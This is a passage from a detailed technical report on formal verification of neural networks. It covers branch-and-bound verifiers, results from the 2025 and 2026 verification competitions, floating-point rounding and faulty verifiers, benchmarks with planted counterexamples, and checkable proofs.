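Splitting the input set into suitable pieces restores exact bounds. Mao and colleagues also prove that one can rewrite any ReLU network to make a strong relaxation exact, by adding neurons that carry the inputs through to the last layer. But computing that relaxation could be intractable, so the method is not yet practical.

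### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

The leading verifiers combine bounds and splits in a method called branch and bound. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes it as a binary tree that starts from the original query and divides at each case split. The verifier computes new bounds for each branch. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, that branch is finished, even if some of its ReLUs are still unstable. Otherwise the verifier splits again.

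The order of the splits matters a great deal, because a good first choice can fix the states of many other ReLUs, while a poor one barely changes the bounds. Verifiers usually choose each split with hand-written rules, but *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning.

Another part of α,β-CROWN, called β-CROWN, uses each split to tighten the bounds without solving a linear program. In the example, the upper bound 0.5 − 0.5x reaches 1 at x = −1. In the half where x ≥ 0, the verifier may add any positive multiple of x, because this can only raise the upper bound there. Adding 0.5x gives a constant bound of 0.5. The multiplier is the β in the name, and the verifier adjusts it along with the slopes.

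This calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that the software library behind α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of sub-problems in one pass. Reluplex, by contrast, explored its cases one at a time.

NeuralSAT records combinations of ReLU states that led to a contradiction and never tries them again, a technique from solvers for logic problems. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN gained a method that discards the parts of a sub-problem it has already ruled out. This more than halved the total running time on queries about the stability of controllers.

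For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use mixed-integer programming, which extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. For the ReLU u in the example, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 records whether the ReLU is active:

u ≥ 0, u ≥ x, u ≤ a, u ≤ x + 1 − a.

Setting a = 1 forces u = x, and setting a = 0 forces u = 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints would add up to 2u ≤ x + 1, which is the top edge of the triangle. A mixed-integer solver therefore starts from the triangle relaxation and splits on variables like a. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) put the limit of such constraint-based methods at around 100,000 ReLUs, and called this a triumph given that the problem is NP-hard.

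### How the competition worked

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, each a set of related queries. A benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants to be included. The 2025 competition had only 16 regular benchmarks and seven verifiers.

The organisers ran every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Most teams chose one with a 24 GB graphics processor. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds per query for a tiny sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

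A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect answer, and received nothing for a timeout or for speed. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark received 100, for a maximum total of 2,400. A benchmark of 12 queries therefore counted as much as one of 1,080. The table shows the top five verifiers and a simple baseline.

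| Place | Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple, which never splits, found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. Finding a counterexample often takes little more than following a gradient, so the sophisticated methods help mainly with proofs.

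Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines most of the techniques described above, including a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". None of its answers was penalised, and it settled only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on a series of research papers going back to 2018. The verification methods were already public, so the result mainly shows that an AI system can now turn them into a competitive tool. But Bak knows the field unusually well, since he has worked on verifiers for years and helps organise the competition.

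The ranking may somewhat overstate the winner's advantage. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and all teams could tune their tools to benchmarks they had seen. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead tested eight earlier verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. The best tools often settled different queries. Three GPU-based tools together settled 2,308 queries about ReLU networks for handwritten digits, but only 948 of these were settled by all three. A developer with an unsettled query may therefore do better to try a second verifier than to give the first one more time.

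### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the competition's benchmarks, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
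| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
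| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGGNet-16 but left 77 unsettled for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations other than ReLUs, such as softmax, that are harder to bound. (The verifier ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. The benchmark's developers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the scoring was unlikely to expose a false proof.)

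The difficulty of verifying a ReLU network depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) points out that the number of unstable neurons limits the depth of the search tree. If only ten of a network's million ReLUs are unstable, verification needs at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sub-problems.

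The size of the input set largely determines how many ReLUs are unstable. Suppose a ReLU has 784 inputs, its weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, and its weighted sum at the original image is 0.3. If every pixel can change by up to δ, the sum can change by up to 784 × 0.05 × δ = 39.2δ. When δ is 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, the sum can change by at most 0.15, so the ReLU stays active. When δ is 2/255, the sum can change by 0.31, which is more than 0.3, so the ReLU becomes unstable.

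The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the input set instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each input gives four pieces for two inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072 pixel values. This is why the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, are easy to verify. Six verifiers besides α,β-CROWN settled at least 31 of the 32 queries.

Several of the aviation and control networks described earlier are also easier to verify because they have few inputs. One benchmark in the competition uses the taxiing controller and its image generator, which have four inputs, and nine verifiers settled all 60 of its queries. In two other benchmarks, verifiers check certificates similar to the one for spacecraft docking, for systems with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 92 of these queries. Collins's bearing networks have 400 to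 800 inputs, but each query varies only some of them. Seven verifiers settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

Researchers still can't reliably tell in advance which queries will be hard. In an experiment by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 868 of 960 queries about a small network, 5×100, in 31 hours of GPU time. For a convolutional network, "Conv Big", it settled 918 of 929 in an hour and a half. They therefore trained a program to predict, while a verifier is running, whether it will finish in time. Stopping runs early when the program predicted they wouldn't finish saved 64 percent of the running time on average and lost few answers.

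### Making a network harder without changing its answers

Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function, so the two versions do not differ in accuracy, training or the property being verified.

The worked example shows how such a rewrite is possible. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) always equals t, we can write any weighted sum z as

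z = ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3.

If z always lies between 2 and 4, ReLU(z) is stable. Replacing z in ReLU(z) with the expression on the right doesn't change the output, but it adds two unstable ReLUs, because z can be above or below 3.

The Relusplitter benchmark contains 120 queries. Some use original networks, including ACAS Xu networks and image classifiers, and others use rewritten networks, for which the time limit is three times as long. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 120 queries, proving 96 and finding counterexamples to the other 24. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 of the 96.

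How hard a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how it is written, not only on the function it computes. This also suggests that developers could look for the opposite kind of rewrite, one that removes unstable neurons before verification starts.

### Networks that encode logic problems

The competition also tested networks built from 3-SAT formulas, like those in the NP-hardness proofs. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 formulas with a satisfying assignment and 50 without one, so the right answers were known in advance. Each formula has between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so the networks have at most 700 ReLUs.

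Four verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) settled all 100 queries, with about 100 seconds per query. NNV and a related tool, n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 queries.

This doesn't conflict with the theory, which concerns how worst-case difficulty grows with problem size. Dedicated logic solvers also handle random formulas with 100 variables easily. Manino designed the benchmark to catch faulty verifiers, and finding the tools' limits would require much larger or more carefully chosen formulas.

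### Training networks for verification

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Unlike adversarial training, which uses individual altered images, certified training computes a bound on the network's worst error over all allowed changes to an image and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. This pushes the network towards weights for which simple bounds are tight.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers for the competition with MTL-IBP, which combines an adversarial error with an error from interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. The last column adds the timeouts, giving the certified accuracy if every timed-out query were provable.

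| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified accuracy plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
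| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classify only 57 or 58 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best classifier trained without regard to attacks. Part of the difference is due to the networks' modest size, seven layers, rather than to certified training. But a network that mislabels more than two in five ordinary photographs is unusable for most purposes, regardless of what a verifier can prove about it.

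In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, which used about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Because of the timeouts, the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 don't show which network is more robust. The wide one has the lower certified accuracy, but it could be more robust if most of its timed-out queries are provable.

The networks trained for 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, although the larger change should make each query harder. This is probably because training for a larger change makes a network easier to bound, though less accurate.

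The competition used 60 queries from these networks, deliberately including many that α,β-CROWN had taken a long time to settle or had failed to settle. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. No other verifier settled more than 20.

### What 93.8 percent does not measure

The winner answered 93.8 percent of the queries, and 1,182 of its answers were counterexamples. In the smaller extended track, α,β-CROWN answered all 245 queries, 154 of them with counterexamples.

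König's study shows how misleading the share of settled queries can be, since it counts both proofs of robustness and counterexamples. With changes of up to 0.012 per pixel, the graphics-processor tools settled 92 percent of the queries about ReLU networks for handwritten digits and 95 percent of those for CIFAR-10. The digit networks were mostly robust, with proofs making up 2,180 of the 2,308 answers. But 2,262 of the 2,364 answers for CIFAR-10 were counterexamples, so those networks were mostly not robust.

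The choice of queries also affects the share. A third of the regular queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have a single layer of 128 ReLUs. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 90.9 percent. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the developers removed images for which CROWN alone could prove robustness, so the rest are harder than average. For the vision transformers, they removed both the easy proofs and the images on which an attack succeeded. For a benchmark on power grids, they adjusted the queries until a simple attack no longer found counterexamples. These choices make sense for comparing verifiers, but they mean the results are not estimates of how often a network is safe.

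The allowed changes are also often tiny, like the camera movements described earlier. The vision transformers are tested on changes of only 1/255, which few people would notice. They label only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

### From image classifiers to language models

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16, and some later models are even larger.

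Memory is one obstacle to closing this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to split α,β-CROWN's work between two GPUs. Dividing the calculation roughly halved memory use for a very wide network, from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But the method fell back on interval bounds in places, which widened the bounds by hundreds of units for a network with six layers. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks.

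That second saving disappeared when the verifier used branch and bound, because each sub-problem needs its own set of adjustable slopes, and these take up most of the memory. One network for handwritten digits has 1.5 MB of weights but needed about 1.5 GB for slopes. Dividing the weights therefore hardly helps, and the next step would be to divide the slopes.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to verify that GPT-2's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. The method combines a local linear approximation with a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002, but some certificates at that setting were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 lowered the rate to 40 percent, and the researchers then found no false certificates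 among 450 test cases. This is encouraging evidence but not a proof, since nothing guarantees that a factor of 2 is always enough.

The property is also far from what people want to know about a language model. A small change to the internal numbers doesn't correspond to a change of wording, and one unchanged token is little evidence about a whole answer. The safeNLP benchmark tests a property closer to meaning. It starts with sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and generated rewordings of them. A language model turns each rewording into 30 numbers, and a small classifier must give the same label throughout the smallest box that contains all the rewordings. α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same for 418 of these queries and found counterexamples for 662. However, this verifies only the small classifier, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that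 matches no real sentence.

Language models are therefore hard to verify for two reasons. The first is their size, which faster methods and more memory may overcome. The second is that nobody can define an answer's honesty or harmlessness as a condition on numbers, just as nobody can specify which pixels show a pedestrian.

### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers still want proofs to be central to the safety of advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that safety-critical AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee would have three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability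 of harm, relative to that model.

The proposal doesn't depend on verifying billion-parameter networks, because a large AI system could write a plan, a program or a small controller, and the verifier could check that output instead of the network. The cruise control and docking proofs already have this form on a small scale, with a model of motion, a condition such as a speed limit, and a controller small enough to check.

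Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies only to a model of the world, never directly to the world. Ruling out an AI system helping to create a dangerous pathogen, for example, would require accurate data on the current state of human biology and a model of it far more detailed than any that exists. Dickson considers strong guarantees against such threats unlikely in the near term.

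Supporters can reply that AI systems are making proofs much easier to produce, and Vibecheck's two months of development are some evidence for this. But easier proofs help mainly with the verifier. In the cases examined so far, engineers could state the property when the inputs were distances and speeds, but had to use weak substitutes when the inputs were images. The dispute is about whether AI can also help people write trustworthy world models and specifications for open-ended tasks, and who would check them.

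## When a proof about a network can be wrong: rounding and faulty verifiers

A proof can be wrong even when engineers have stated the right property. Most verifiers analyse an idealised network that calculates with real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after every step. Verifiers are also large programs and may contain bugs.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The most common machine-learning libraries use 32 bits per number by default, which gives about seven significant digits, and some specialised chips use only 16 or 8 bits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) explains that each operation adds a small rounding error, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

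*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, calculated with 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounding down. Just above 2⁵³, this format can store only every second whole number, so adding the 1 first has no effect and the result is 0. Subtracting first gives 0 + 1 = 1. If a network advised an aircraft to turn whenever this sum was greater than 0.5, its advice would depend on the order of addition.

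Trained networks rarely contain numbers that large, but in 32-bit arithmetic much smaller ones have the same effect. For example, calculating 1,000 + 0.00002 − 1,000 from left to right gives 0, while subtracting 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adding 0.00002 gives 0.00002. This difference matters only when two scores almost tie or an output is close to its limit. But a proof is supposed to cover every allowed input, including those that produce such cases, and the two best scores in an ACAS Xu network are often very close.

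ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't specify the order of operations, and fast methods for computing convolutional layers regroup the additions. The same file can therefore give different outputs on two machines.

Rounding can also break a property that is easy to prove on paper. SoftSign, a smooth activation function, computes x/(1 + |x|), which never falls as x rises. Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version can fall. It gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. In the second case, 1 + x should be 16.00000286, but the 32-bit format can't store that number, so the program rounds it up to 16.00000381 and divides by slightly too much.

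Manino and colleagues tested how often this matters for whole networks by translating networks from an earlier verification competition into C, a language common in embedded software, and rerunning the known counterexamples. For 2 of 208 false properties, about 1 percent, none of the counterexamples still worked. These errors are harmless because they only make a network look worse than it is. The researchers had no way to check the more dangerous case, in which a proved property is false for the C program.

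Verifiers themselves also use floating point for speed, so an upper bound they compute may be slightly too low. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their floating-point version of Reluplex did not guarantee soundness. α,β-CROWN still uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes networks that researchers built on which verifiers' proofs fail because of rounding.

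### How often verifiers make mistakes

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Queries settled | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
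| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | networks that encode 3-SAT formulas (14) |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | digit images with a learned distortion (7) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | generated images of a vehicle ahead (2) |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | networks that encode 3-SAT formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

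Agate's total is high because a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. Its developer has since fixed the bug. Invalid counterexamples do little harm because they are easy to detect, but the table doesn't separate them from false proofs, which are far more serious.

A low count of penalised answers is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox tests a network at many points and searches for extreme outputs, then answers "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, yet the competition accepted 204 of them as correct and penalised only two SobolBox answers in total. Many properties in the benchmarks are true, so a tool can correctly answer "unsat" without proving anything.

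The organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every vision-transformer query in the 2023 competition, and no other tool could refute them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The 2026 competition can't rule out that ACT's vision-transformer proofs are also unsound.

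Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network computes y = x, the input may lie between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

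Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy its conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the same software, and they use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof only if the outputs break the property exactly. If the outputs break it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points. These rules make the scoring reproducible, but the organisers' own run is also rounded, so a borderline counterexample may be valid on their computer and invalid on another.

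### Counterexamples planted on purpose

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch false proofs without a second verifier. Its networks have known counterexamples that ordinary searches miss.

The researchers began with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and gave each one a random label. For half of the inputs, they chose a random point near the edge of the allowed range and trained the network to mislabel it. At the same time, they trained the network on adversarial examples to label the rest of the range correctly. These conflicting aims produce a tiny pocket of wrong answers. In two networks they measured, the planted points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from a correctly labelled point, while the inputs could change by up to 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

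The researchers then attacked each network from 1,000 starting points, taking 5,000 steps from each, and also ran a standard suite of attacks. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples, across 26 networks, that these attacks failed to find. The benchmark also includes inputs without planted counterexamples so that a developer can't assume every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs:

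- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** each "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both tools use the same software library, auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.
- **Marabou**, in its 2023 version, "proved" 29 of 30 false properties of three networks, two of them vision transformers. Its developers suspect the way it used an external solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

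PyRAT gave no false proofs, and no verifier gave one for an ordinary fully connected or convolutional ReLU network. The errors appeared only with less common operations. As the shared bug shows, two verifiers that rely on the same library can make the same mistake, so agreement between them can be misleading.

SoundnessBench joined the competition, but Kaulen and colleagues state that in 2025 every query had a counterexample. A tool that never attempted a proof would therefore have looked sound. The 2026 version has 60 queries and mixes true and false properties. Five verifiers each proved 14 of them. Vibecheck also found 39 counterexamples and made no errors, while NeuralSAT found 13 and made eight errors. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and made one error, its only one in the competition.

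### Leaving room for rounding errors

A verifier can keep rounding errors in its own calculations from making its bounds wrong by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This is called outward rounding, and it can make the bounds looser. With two decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.33 to 0.34.

However, the intervals widen with every operation, so the verifier may no longer be able to prove a property that holds by a narrow margin. Verification is also slower. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't make that claim for graphics processors, which the fastest verifiers depend on.

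The deployed network may add its numbers in a different order from the verifier, so the verifier also needs a margin for every weighted sum. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For the ReLU with 784 inputs in the previous section, the absolute values add up to at most 39.2 if every input lies between 0 and 1, so a margin of about 0.002 is enough. This is small compared with 0.15, the most the sum can move when each pixel changes by one brightness step.

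With 16-bit BFloat16 numbers throughout, the error in each operation can be 65,536 times larger. The margin would then be about 120, and the bound would be useless.

### Verifying the arithmetic that actually runs

*No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the full-precision network is the wrong thing to verify. The alternative is to verify the network in the number format it will run in. Finite precision makes the number of possible inputs finite, but five 32-bit inputs still have about 10⁴⁸ combinations, too many to check one by one.

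In theory, finite-width arithmetic may even make verification harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in this arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the conditions concern individual bits. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than both. For real-valued ReLU networks, proving safety is coNP-complete. The result doesn't show that ordinary queries become PSPACE-complete, because conditions on individual bits can express more than the simple ranges in most queries.

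Engineers often round the weights as well, to save memory. One proof could cover every rounded version of a network if it let each weight vary within a small range. But then varying weights multiply varying inputs, so the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm proves that checking whether some choice of weights and inputs breaks the property is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks without ReLUs, which can be verified in polynomial time when the weights are fixed.

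The most direct approach is to verify the program code. Engineers already routinely use software verifiers to find bugs in industrial programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 tasks in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answers were known in advance, and each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per task.

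On average, the tools answered 11 percent of the tasks correctly and 3 percent incorrectly. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones, all of which reported faults that didn't exist. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, came second with 162 correct answers and none incorrect. Nearly all the successes involved single layers, single functions or very small networks.

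These tools are far behind network verifiers on networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. ESBMC solved 16 of 96 tasks with such networks, and none of the 16 had more than eight variables. Network verifiers handled up to 100 variables in the 2026 competition, but they could ignore rounding.

Software verifiers have bugs too. An earlier edition of this benchmark exposed a previously unnoticed error in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, and the number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero. A later version, from 2025, answered 231 tasks correctly and ten incorrectly, while the 2026 version answered only 114 correctly but made no errors.

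### Proofs that a small program can check

Engineers don't have to trust a verifier if it records its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that leading verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and provide no evidence for an "unsat" answer.

The two-ReLU network used earlier, y = u − v with u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x), shows what such a proof looks like. The proof of y − x ≤ 0.25 consists of one case split and three multipliers for each half:

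| Half | Equations | Multipliers | Sum of the multiplied equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | u − x = 0, v = 0, y − u + v = 0 | 1, −1, 1 | y − x = 0 |
| x ≤ 0 | u = 0, v + x = 0, y − u + v = 0 | 1, −1, 1 | y − x = 0 |

The checker confirms that the two halves cover every case. For each half, it then multiplies the equations by the verifier's multipliers and adds the results. Both sums contradict y − x > 0.25, so no counterexample exists. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

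*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou and tested them on 113 ACAS Xu queries that Marabou had answered with "unsat". The proofs had more than 1.46 million final cases in total. The checker rejected the multipliers for 77 of these cases, probably because of rounding, and fully accepted the proofs for 97 queries. cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed each of the 77 cases in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were correct even where its proofs were flawed.

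To record the proofs, the researchers had to switch off some of the methods Marabou uses to tighten bounds, because these could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also cover only what happens after Marabou has simplified the query, so the checker would miss an error in the simplification.

Duong and colleagues designed a proof format for several verifiers. It records only which ReLUs are active or inactive in each final case, and the checker solves the remaining problem itself. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports tests on 400 true properties of 16 ReLU networks of 27,000 to 1.7 million parameters, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. With NeuralSAT as the verifier, the new checker confirmed 363 proofs, compared with 70 for Marabou and its checker.

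The new checker has only 800 lines of code, but it relies on Gurobi, a large commercial solver that also uses floating-point arithmetic. Marabou's checker needs only multiplication and addition, so there is less to trust, but its proofs must contain all the multipliers. Neither kind of proof covers rounding in the deployed network, since both describe the network in exact arithmetic.

Checking time also varies. The checker confirmed between 93.7 and 99.4 percent of proofs within the time limit across two versions each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The better version of NeuralSAT produced proofs with 95 cases on average, compared with 230 for α,β-CROWN, but its cases were each harder to check. The largest proof in the tests had more than 10,000 cases.

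Storage is another obstacle, particularly for proofs that contain multipliers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods that shrink proofs by 37 to 82 percent by removing unnecessary parts. The competition's organisers want to eventually require a proof for every "unsat" answer, but they have not set a date.
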